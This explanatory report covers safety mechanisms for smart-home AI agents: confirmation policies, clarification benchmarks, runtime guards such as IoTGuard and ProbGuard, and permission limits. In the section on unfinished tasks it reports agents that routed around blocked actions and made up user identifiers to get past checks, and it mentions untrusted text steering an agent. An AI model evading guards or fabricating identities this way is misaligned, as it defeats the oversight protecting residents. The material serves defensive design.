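Spoken confirmations do little against intruders, because a burglar who shouts "unlock the front door" through an open window can also shout "yes". The platform has to check who is answering, for example by requiring a PIN or sending the question to the resident's phone.

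### What Google and Home Assistant require

Google has mostly handled risky commands by refusing them or sending the user to another app. When it added home controls to the Gemini phone app in 2024, it described them as "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical purposes" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *1st November 2024*). The app could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and instead gave the user a link to the Google Home app. Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta* describes the same division, in which users can control lights from a phone's lock screen but smart locks only through the Google Home app.

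This redirection works as a confirmation, because the user has to repeat the command by hand. It also helps verify who is asking, since a person shouting through a window does not have the resident's phone.

The limit applied to watches too. Replying to ElPell in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a Google community specialist explained that Gemini blocks unlocking doors and garage doors, and suggested switching the watch back to the older Google Assistant, which still allowed unlocking. Google's September 2026 connection for outside agents also excludes unlocking doors.

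The rules for speakers are less explicit. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says that once someone switches the assistant on, everyone in the home can use it. Household managers can restrict spoken searches of camera history to people whose voices the system recognises. The page mentions no similar restriction, PIN or confirmation for locks.

Refusals can also leave a routine incomplete. According to Google, Gemini skips any unsupported action in a routine. A resident who starts a bedtime routine by voice might then go to bed believing that every step had run. This is a missing action, even though the routine contains the right steps.

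Google requires a person to save any rule that its "Help me create" feature generates. Outside agents can now create rules too, but whether a resident approves those rules first may depend on the agent.

In Home Assistant, the owner makes the main decision in advance by choosing which devices a model can access. Exposing a lock to a voice assistant amounts to permanent approval to operate the lock, unless the owner adds another safeguard. Claude asks for permission before it calls Home Assistant's tools, but a different agent might not.

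### When models ask for clarification

*SMH-Bench* tests, among other things, whether models ask the user when they should. It evaluates 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. In 150 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. Some of these requests are complaints ("The room is too dark"), some describe an occasion ("I am going to rest for a while"), and some omit a detail, such as how long the oven should heat lunch. The model has to work out the answer from the context or ask a suitable question. Another 150 tasks are requests for scheduled or conditional automations.

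Each model did the tasks in two settings. In the direct setting, it received a full description of the home, including the current state and functions of every device, and gave one structured answer. It had to label the answer as an action or a clarification, and it could not correct a command that failed. In the interactive setting, the model started with only a list of rooms and devices. It used tools to look up states and functions, sent commands one at a time and could try again after an error. It could ask a question by replying in ordinary language.

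The table gives success rates as percentages for four of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous, direct | Ambiguous, interactive | Automation, direct | Automation, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3 | 91.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.3 | 85.3 | 52.0 | 64.0 |

On ambiguous requests, 12 of the 13 models did better in the interactive setting. On automations, seven did worse, five did better and one did equally well. Newer models probably score higher on both.

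Looking things up step by step may have improved the models' results on ambiguous requests by helping them focus on the relevant facts. It gave them no extra information, because the direct setting supplied every device's state from the start. The labels may also explain part of the gain, since only the direct setting uses them. In that setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question 33 times when it should have acted, and acted 32 times when it should have asked.

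These counts also give a rough idea of how often models ask needlessly. GPT-5.4 asked needlessly 60 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 14 times, but Claude acted without asking 46 times when it needed to ask, compared with 25 times for GPT-5.4. An agent can reduce either kind of error by asking more or less often, so a low rate of needless questions is not enough to show good judgement.

Gemini's drop on automations is ten tasks out of 150. Its rules failed the check on triggers and conditions 18 times in the interactive setting, compared with four in the direct one. Stopping to ask can also cause a failure. In one interactive task, the user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever sensors in certain areas detected someone. The model inspected the sensors, found that only some were available, asked about this and never created the rule. *SMH-Bench* counted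 this as an error, but a resident might have welcomed the question.

GPT-5 scored each of the model's clarifying questions, using the request, a summary of the home and the conversation so far. A question passed if it asked for important missing information, such as the device, the action or the time. It failed if the context already contained the answer, or if it was as vague as "What do you want to do?" Human experts agreed with GPT-5 on 98% of 200 sampled cases.

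This agreement makes the scoring fairly credible, but GPT-5 also wrote the requests, so the test may favour models that judge what is unclear in the same way. The test also does not show whether residents would find the questions worth answering.

### Rejecting impossible requests

Some requests need no question because the home cannot carry them out. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, present an agent that handles such requests in two stages:

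1. A language model compares the request with a snapshot of the home and classifies it as valid, invalid or mixed. The agent rejects an invalid request immediately.
2. For other requests, the model writes the commands. Ordinary software then checks that each command's room exists, that the room contains the device and that the device supports the action. It replaces any command that fails with an error marker and keeps the rest.

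In the researchers' example, one request covers a reading lamp in the bedroom, a dehumidifier in the kitchen and the lock on the front door. The kitchen has no dehumidifier, so the agent turns on the lamp, locks the door and reports that it could not find the dehumidifier.

Jin and colleagues tested the design on HomeBench with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They compared the design with the same model given four worked examples. The table shows the percentage of requests each handled correctly.

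| Request | Model with examples | Two-stage design |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 66.96 | 50.40 |
| Invalid, one device | 14.07 | 87.04 |
| Valid, several devices | 37.55 | 50.00 |
| Invalid, several devices | 0.00 | 38.46 |
| Mixed | 0.49 | 24.49 |
| All | 29.98 | 58.56 |

The design is much better than the plain model at rejecting impossible requests but worse at handling the simplest valid ones. Its overall lead therefore depends on how many requests are impossible, and HomeBench contains unusually many. In a home that received only single-device requests, the plain model would get more of them right if more than about 82% were valid. Most residents probably know which devices they own, so a real home could easily exceed that share.

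A wrong action does more harm than a needless refusal. In one test, a user asked an older agent, SAGE, to set a dehumidifier in the store room, which had none, and SAGE changed the one in the study instead. A needless refusal is annoying, but the resident at least knows that nothing has happened.

The second stage seems to account for most of the rejections of invalid requests. In a separate test of 1,000 tasks, the agent rejected 83.29% of invalid single-device requests without the first stage and 88.69% with it. A platform could therefore get much of the benefit from the second stage alone, which needs no judgement by a model.

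SAGE's overall score in the paper, 1.77%, appears to be a mistake. Its scores for each type of request, weighted by the number of requests of that type in HomeBench, average about 29.5%, almost the same as the plain model's.

A second test checked whether the agents asked needless questions, using 50 tasks from SAGE's own benchmark and the model GPT-4o-mini. Of the tasks clear enough to do without help, the two-stage agent completed 71.43% without asking, compared with 42.86% for SAGE. On ambiguous tasks, both correctly asked for help 75% of the time.

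SAGE asked needless questions in at most 57% of the clear tasks, and the two-stage agent did so in at most 29%. These are upper limits because an agent can also fail a clear task by doing the wrong thing. Jin and colleagues conclude that SAGE asked needless questions in more than half of the clear tasks, but their figures don't establish this.

The home's state can make a question unnecessary. Suppose a bedroom has two lamps, and a resident says "Turn on the lamp." If one lamp is already on, the agent can turn on the other without asking. If both are off, it needs to ask which one.

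### Whether people can judge what they approve

Asking for confirmation makes the resident responsible for the final check, so it helps only if the resident understands the proposal. Corno and colleagues examined this with EUDebug, a tool that warns people about problems as they create rules. They recruited 15 university students with no programming experience. Each student entered 12 rules from a sheet of paper, five of which caused a problem with earlier rules. When EUDebug displayed a warning, the student could step through a simulation of the problem before discarding the rule or saving it anyway.

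| Problem | Saved the rule | Discarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Coming home turns the kitchen lamp both on and off | 1 | 14 |
| Leaving work locks the office door, which arms a camera, which unlocks the door | 0 | 15 |
| Coming home turns the lamp on and also makes it change colour | 12 | 3 |
| Playing a song produces two posts on Twitter | 2 | 13 |
| Three services copy the same photo to each other forever | 3 | 12 |

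Most of these decisions were sensible. Of the 12 students who kept the colour-changing rule, 11 could explain why it was harmless. But students sometimes made the right choice for the wrong reason. All 15 discarded the rule that unlocked the office door, but four of them considered only that rule and missed the chain leading to it. Six misunderstood the photo loop, including all three who saved it.

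Problems involving a chain of rules were harder to understand than those between two rules with the same trigger. A chain also links the heater and window, and it includes the air temperature, which no rule controls directly.

Students explained the problem correctly 78% of the time after the warning alone and 84% of the time after also using the simulation. This is weak evidence for the simulation, because students chose whether to open it. For the loop, four of eight answers were correct after the warning alone, and five of seven after the simulation as well. The students could also heed warnings easily, because they had no personal use for the rules they discarded.

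Zhang and colleagues studied a task closer to approving an agent's proposal. Their 30 participants spent 84 hours in total repairing faulty rules in a simulated house. Ten made the repairs by hand, and the other 20 used tools that proposed them. With one tool, participants marked on a timeline when a device had done the wrong thing. The other tool inferred this from their behaviour, for example when they closed a blind that had just opened automatically. For each proposed repair, participants could see what the changed rules would have done over the home's recorded history.

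Approving a repair was easier than writing one. In 21 sessions, participants working by hand misunderstood how the parts of a rule work, and all 21 ended in failure. The same confusion appeared in 43 sessions with the tools, but 26 of those still ended with a correct repair.

However, the approvals were unreliable. In 10 of the 100 sessions with the tools, participants rejected every correct repair. One participant thought an extra condition would make a blind open more often, but the condition would have prevented the unwanted opening.

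Participants also misread the proposals in 46 of the 100 sessions, taking "above" for "below" or "open" for "close". This happened in only one of the 50 sessions without the tools. The researchers suggest that people are more likely to misread rules they did not write, which include every rule written by a home agent.

Participants looked at the replay of past behaviour in only 9 of the 100 sessions, even though the researchers had explained it beforehand. Many residents will not open a separate explanation, so an agent should put the most important consequence in the question itself.

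Residents might also start approving requests out of habit if nearly all of them are harmless. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured this for home agents. Neither of these studies can show whether it happens, because participants worked under observation and the researchers had planted the faults. In a real home, a resident might correctly approve a hundred requests before the first one that should be refused.

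### Two confirmations for the heater

At 16:30, the resident of the example household asks for the bedroom to be at 26 °C by 18:00. The agent could reply, "Shall I turn on the bedroom heater now, to reach 26 °C by 18:00?" The question is accurate and would let the resident catch a mistake about the room, temperature or time. But it mostly repeats the request, so it gives the resident no reason to refuse.

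A more useful confirmation would be "At 26 °C, your rule for hot days will open the bedroom window, probably around 17:30, before you're home. Shall I stop at 24 °C?" This gives the resident new information and a way to avoid the problem.

The agent can write the second message only if an earlier check has supplied four facts:

- Rule 1 opens the window above 25 °C.
- The bedroom warms by about 1 °C every ten minutes, so it passes 25 °C soon after 17:30.
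- Nobody is due home before 18:00.
- The household does not want a window open while nobody is home.

The agent needs the first three to predict that the window will open, and the fourth to have a reason to mention this rather than the heater's other effects. It could give a general warning such as "This may affect other automations" without any check, but that would be true of so many commands that it would not help the resident decide.

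The word "probably" matters because if the room warmed more slowly, the window would stay closed until the resident arrived. After several confident warnings about windows that never open, a resident may ignore the next one.

Mentioning the rule is useful because people forget what they have automated. In EUDebug's study, students opened the simulation 28 times, and in five of those cases they found it helpful because it reminded them of an earlier rule. They had created those rules less than an hour before, whereas a user might have created Rule 1 several summers ago. *My IoT Puzzle* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents a tool whose warnings show the existing rule that conflicts with the new one. In a small study, its explanations helped six participants understand and fix such conflicts.

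The agent also needs to decide what to do if the resident does not answer. Warming the bedroom from 19 °C to 24 °C takes 50 minutes, so the agent can wait until 17:10 and still finish by 18:00. If the resident has not answered by 17:10, heating to 24 °C is a reasonable default, because it gives them most of what they asked for and keeps the window closed. If the question were about unlocking the front door, the agent should leave the door locked.

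For a scheduled workflow, the best time to ask is when the resident makes the request. A question at 16:50, when the heater is due to start, might arrive while the resident is driving.

### Choosing when to ask

An agent could use one of three policies to decide when to ask for confirmation. It could ask about every action on certain devices, such as locks and windows. It could ask before any action it cannot undo. Or it could ask when a check predicts an effect the household has ruled out. The table applies these policies to five actions, assuming that the household wants its windows closed and its front door locked whenever nobody is home.

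| Proposed action | By device | By reversibility | By predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the hall light | No | No | No |
| Start the dishwasher | No | Yes | No |
| Open the bedroom window with a resident in the room | Yes | No | No |
| Unlock the front door while nobody is home | Yes | Depends on what counts as undoing it | Yes |
| Heat the empty bedroom to 26 °C | No | No | Yes |

The simplest policy is for the agent to ask before operating any device on a list. Ordinary software can apply the list, so the policy still works if the model misreads a request or an attacker misleads the model. Google's Gemini phone app handles locks in roughly this way. However, the agent would ask about the window even when a resident is standing beside it, and would never ask about the heater. Adding the heater to the list would not solve the problem, because the agent would then ask on every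 cold day, and nothing in the policy would make it mention the window.

Reversibility is a good guide to whether a wrong guess matters. If the agent turns on the wrong lamp, the resident can correct it in seconds, so answering a question may take more effort than fixing the error. This works only if someone notices the error, and nobody would notice a bedroom overheating in an empty house. Reversibility is also a less reliable guide for locks, because relocking a door does not undo a burglary that happened while it was unlocked.

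Only the third policy catches the heater and the window. It also leads to few questions if the check is accurate and the household has ruled out only effects it objects to. Asking about every chain between rules would be excessive, because many participants in McCall and colleagues' survey did not always object to such patterns. The policy's main weakness is that the agent will not ask about effects the check cannot predict, such as a robot vacuum setting off a motion sensor that is missing from the model of the home.

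These policies can work together. An agent could always ask before unlocking a door or disarming an alarm, and use the predicted effects of other actions to decide whether to ask. When a request is unclear, it could ask for clarification or guess, depending on whether the action can be undone.

A standing rule justifies asking the resident for confirmation even when no check has found a problem. A rule that starts the heater every afternoon runs 365 times a year, but the resident has to confirm it only once. The question should make clear that the rule will run every day, because the resident may have meant only today.

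## Blocking an action as it is about to run

Even if a plan is sound when the resident approves it, later events can cause a window to open while nobody is home. Suppose the example household's agent proposes at 16:30 to heat the bedroom to 24 °C and turn the heater off at 17:20. A simulation shows the window staying shut, and the resident agrees. The heater may then lose its network connection and miss the command to stop. A housemate may stop by, turn the heater up by hand and leave, or a rule in another company's app may restart the heater when electricity gets cheaper. In each case, the bedroom can get hotter than 25 °C while the house is empty, and Rule 1 then opens the window.

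A runtime guard checks each action at the moment it is due, against the same kind of safety properties as the earlier checks.

### How IoTGuard intercepts an action

Celik, Tan and McDaniel (2019) built *IOTGUARD*, a guard for IFTTT rules and SmartThings apps, which at the time were small programs with their own triggers, conditions and actions. It works in four steps.

1. Before a user installs an app, IoTGuard adds code to it. The code identifies the event that triggers each action, the conditions on the action and any values the app sends, such as a temperature. It also puts a test in front of the action.
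2. When an event occurs, the app sends this information to a local server before it operates any device.
3. The server adds the events and actions to a graph. If one app's action triggers another app, the server joins the two.
4. The server compares the graph with a list of policies and replies to the app, which carries out an action only if the reply allows it.

In the researchers' example, an app switches the lights on and off while the user is away to make the house look occupied. When the lights come on, a second app sets the home to "home" mode. A third app responds to that mode by unlocking the patio door and turning on the heater and a slow cooker. Each app is reasonable by itself. IoTGuard traces the chain of events from the lights to the door, and blocks the commands that would unlock the door and turn on the appliances.

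IoTGuard has 36 policies. Thirty concern particular devices, such as "The windows must not be open when the heater is on." Four cover general patterns, including loops and contradictory commands, and two cover information and commands that pass between trusted and untrusted sources. When commands contradict each other, the user has to specify which one to block. Otherwise, IoTGuard either enforces the first policy that matches or asks the user.

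The window policy fits the example household, but IoTGuard might not apply it to Rule 1. IoTGuard's graph joins apps through devices, events and modes, and warm air is none of these, so nothing would link the heater to the window. Ding, Hu and Cheng later designed IoTSafe, a guard that also covers physical interactions. A simpler guard could ignore the cause and check whether the heater is on when the command to open the window arrives.

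### What IoTGuard caught

Celik and colleagues first wrote 20 flawed apps that together broke the policies 12 times, and IoTGuard caught all 12 violations. In one group of apps, smoke turned on the lights, turning on the lights set "home" mode, and that mode locked the door. IoTGuard stopped the door from locking. Because the researchers wrote both the faults and the policies, this test shows that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would miss in a real home.

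The researchers then ran 35 official SmartThings apps and 30 IFTTT rules in a simulated home with 29 devices. IoTGuard enforced 11 policies. The paper lists 16 blocked states in its abstract, but 18 in its results section for the apps that ran together. Neither number measures how often real homes have these problems, because the researchers connected some apps to every switch in the home and tried the full range of settings. In one case, a heater and an air conditioner ran together only because both had the same temperature threshold.

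An unmodified app took about 0.52 seconds from event to action. IoTGuard added a delay of about 90 milliseconds for one app and 122 milliseconds for ten interacting apps. Real devices often take more than a second to respond, so a resident would hardly notice the added delay.

Conditions can still change in the short time between the check and the end of the action. For example, the last resident could walk out while the window motor is running, after the guard has allowed the command.

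### Predicting a violation before it happens

IoTGuard checks an action just before an app takes it, which can be too late if the danger builds up gradually. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on a stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a package. Neither action is dangerous by itself, but the risk grows the longer the robot is away. The paper's guard, ProbGuard, estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that chance gets too low.

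ProbGuard first reduces the home to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of facts is an abstract state. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. If the agent left state *i* a total of *nᵢ* times, counting steps on which nothing changed, and went to state *j* on *nᵢⱼ* of them, the estimated probability of that move is:

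*P*(*j* | *i*) = (*nᵢⱼ* + 1) / (*nᵢ* + *kᵢ*)

Here *kᵢ* is the number of possible moves from state *i*. Adding 1 to each count keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it never happened in the recordings.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A model checker uses it to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

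Suppose the example household records 100 steps that start with the heater on, the window closed and nobody home. Nothing changes in 74 of them, a resident arrives in 20, and the window opens in 6. Adding one to each of the three counts gives estimated probabilities of 75/103, 21/103 and 7/103. If a resident's arrival ends the danger, the chance that the window opens first is 7/(7 + 21), or 25%, which leaves a 75% chance of staying safe. A guard with a threshold of 90% would therefore intervene as soon as the heater came on.

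This example also shows the method's main weakness. The model gives the same 75% at 16:35, when the bedroom is at 19.5 °C, and at 17:25, when it is at 24.5 °C, because none of its facts is about temperature. Adding the fact "the bedroom is above 24 °C" would separate the two cases. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out a relevant fact can bias the estimates and that their statistical guarantees do not cover this error.

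ProbGuard was tested on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. ProbGuard's own model was built from 30 recorded runs of each task.

| Intervention | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt the agent | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt the agent | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
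| Halt the agent | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt the agent | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting made the agent safe mostly by preventing it from completing tasks. Without a guard, the percentages of unsafe and successful runs add up to about 100, which suggests that each run was one or the other. At the strictest setting they add up to 13, so about 87% of runs apparently ended with no harm and no result. Warning the agent preserved most of its usefulness and still cut unsafe behaviour by about two-thirds, but the model can ignore a warning because it is only text.

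Thirty runs are also too few for a formal guarantee. The researchers calculate that estimating the probability to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs of a household task. A resident is unlikely to let an agent practise that many times in a real home, though it could do so in a simulated one.

False alarms depend heavily on the threshold. In the researchers' separate tests on self-driving cars, raising the threshold from 30% to 50% increased the share of safe drives with false alarms from zero to 75%. Speed is less of a problem, because ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities in advance and look them up in under 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

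### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

Blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the whole task ends well. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for users under written policies. Guards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a guard blocked one route, the agents often found another unsafe one. Some made up user identifiers to get past a check.

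The figure comes from a single study that did not involve homes, so it is a poor estimate of how a home agent would perform. But a home agent could plausibly behave the same way. If a guard stops the agent from using the bedroom heater, the agent might switch on a fan heater through a smart plug that no policy mentions. A policy about the result, such as a limit on the temperature of an empty room, would be harder to get around than one about a particular heater.

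The survey concludes that runtime monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short periods. Static checks can cover a complete plan, but only if the plan exists before the agent starts. An agent that decides each step after seeing the last one has no complete plan to check, so neither method can fully replace the other.

One system in the survey, Agent-C, makes the model replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of useful results from 66.1% to 70.6%. A guard can therefore help the agent finish the task if it provides a permitted alternative as well as blocking the forbidden action.

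### Limiting what the agent can reach

A home's owner can also restrict the agent's permissions, which doesn't require knowing the home's current state. In October 2026, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* described an agent for Home Assistant that could use only tools its developers had written by hand. The agent needed a temporary access token, which the owner could cancel at any time. It had no access to the operating system or the network settings, and the test home contained no critical devices.

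These limits were still looser than the ones Home Assistant usually places on voice assistants. The developers chose a different connection so that the agent could do more, including some administrative tasks. When they asked it for information from the restricted parts of the system, the agent looked for it with the tools it had and failed to get it. This was an informal trial, and the study did not measure how well the restrictions prevent harm.

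The developers instead measured ability, testing six models on 250 HomeBench requests that mix possible and impossible operations. They scored the commands with F1, which penalises both missing and unwanted commands. The best score, 89.9%, is not comparable with HomeBench's success rates because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers.

The models did much worse on 25 cases that required recovering from a failure, such as a power cut, disagreeing sensors or an automation that stopped halfway. Their scores ranged from 33% to 49%, with margins of error of up to about ten points, so the test does not reliably show which model or method was best. But the low scores are a reason to doubt that an agent will recover well after a guard blocks one of its actions, since a blocked action also leaves a task half finished.

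### Checking where a command came from

A guard that reads only device states cannot determine whether the resident asked for the window to open or someone else caused it. Information-flow labels can supply that information. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues (2017) gave each trigger and action in IFTTT's rules, then called recipes, a secrecy label, which records who can know about an event, and an integrity label, which records who can cause it.

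The integrity labels run from "trusted", for events that only the user should be able to cause, to "untrusted", for events that anyone can cause. Between them are labels for reliable outside sources such as weather reports, for people near the device, for a limited group online, and for unknown groups of people. A recipe has an integrity violation if a less trusted trigger controls a more trusted action. For example, one recipe sets the user's phone wallpaper to the top-voted photo on a Reddit forum, which lets the forum's members control the phone's appearance.

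Of 19,323 recipes, 22.9% had only integrity violations and another 10.3% had both integrity and secrecy violations, so about a third let a less trusted source affect something more trusted. Some of these violations were uncertain because the label depended on the user's settings. Counting only definite violations reduces the share to about 27%.

Many of these recipes are harmless. The most common kind of integrity violation connects a reliable outside source, such as a well-known news site, to something the user controls. The researchers examined a sample of 200 recipes with violations of either kind and judged that a little over a third were unlikely to cause harm and around 10% might increase the risk of physical damage. The count also includes recipes involving online accounts and phones, so it does not measure the number of risky home devices.

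*How Risky are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* later examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed and found that significantly fewer posed realistic risks than earlier work had suggested. A guard that blocked every violation of this kind would therefore stop many rules that people want.

An agent that reads outside text, such as emails or web pages, has the same problem, because less trusted text can influence the commands the agent sends to trusted devices.

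IoTGuard includes a simple version of these labels. In the simulated home, it blocked a rule that turned on a light whenever anyone posted a particular Christmas hashtag on Twitter. The person who installed that rule may have wanted strangers to control the light, and the label alone doesn't show whether they did.

### The guard at 17:30

Suppose the example household installs a guard that enforces "no window is open while nobody is home." At 16:30 the agent turns on the heater, as in the original request for 26 °C, but doesn't schedule it to turn off. The guard allows this because the window is closed. Just after 17:30 the bedroom passes 25 °C, and Rule 1 sends the command to open the window. The guard finds that nobody is home and blocks the command.

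The guard has to sit between the devices and everything that can operate them. If it checked only the agent's tool calls, it would approve the heater command at 16:30 and miss the window command, which comes from Rule 1. It would also check a scheduled workflow when the agent registers it, but not the actions that the platform carries out hours later.

Blocking the command keeps the window shut but does not change Rule 1. The next time the bedroom gets too warm in an empty house, Rule 1 will issue the command again, and if the guard is off, the window will open. Adding the condition "while somebody is home" to the rule would be a lasting fix. The guard can report what it blocked and why, so that someone knows the rule needs changing.

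The heater also stays on, so the bedroom overheats as it did after the repair to Rule 1. When the resident arrives, Rule 1 does not open the window, because the temperature rose above 25 °C half an hour earlier and has not crossed that level again. The resident gets no explanation for the heat or the closed window.

In other cases the guard has no command to block. If the last resident leaves while the window is open, the guard would have to close the window, as Rule 4 does in the repaired household. It would then have to issue commands as well as block them.

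### When blocking is dangerous

For some devices, doing nothing is more dangerous than acting. Two of IoTGuard's policies conflict if a fire starts at night. One requires the door to be locked while the user is asleep, and the other requires it to be unlocked when there is smoke. If the guard applies the first policy and blocks an unlock command, it could trap the people inside.

Celik and colleagues discuss a similar conflict over water. A smoke alarm opens a valve to supply the sprinklers, and a leak detector closes the same valve when it senses moisture, so the sprinklers could cut off their own supply by wetting the detector. They also describe a user on holiday who wants the door to unlock for a security service during a set period, while a general policy keeps it locked. They leave better handling of blocked actions to future work.

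A household can decide in advance what should happen in place of a blocked action. The table gives some possibilities.

| Command | Danger if the guard only blocks it | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Open the window in an empty, heated bedroom | The room keeps getting hotter | Keep the window closed, turn off the heater and tell the resident |
| Turn on the heater in an empty house during a hard frost | The pipes freeze | Heat the house to a low, fixed temperature |
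| Open the sprinkler valve while a leak detector is wet | The fire spreads | Allow the command while there is smoke |
| Unlock the front door while there is smoke | Someone cannot get out | Allow the command, whatever other policies require |

With the last response, a false smoke alarm could leave an empty house unlocked. Most people would probably accept that risk, since someone could die if the door stayed locked during a real fire.

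Asking the resident about a blocked action works well only when there is time for an answer. Celik and colleagues point out that someone has to be awake to approve a request. During a fire, the guard has to follow a decision the household made in advance.

Halting the agent can also be dangerous. If ProbGuard stops the robot after it has left the kitchen, the stove stays on. The researchers suggest that the robot could return to the kitchen, turn the stove off remotely or ask a person for help. A guard therefore needs to check which devices are in a dangerous state before it stops the agent controlling them.

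An app with IoTGuard's code runs an action only after the server allows it, so a server failure would probably block every action, including unlocking the door in a fire. Allowing every action during a failure could open the window in an empty house. The household can instead choose a default for each command, so that if the server does not respond, the window stays closed but a smoke alarm can still unlock the door. A lock that can be turned by hand from the inside lets people out even if all the software fails.
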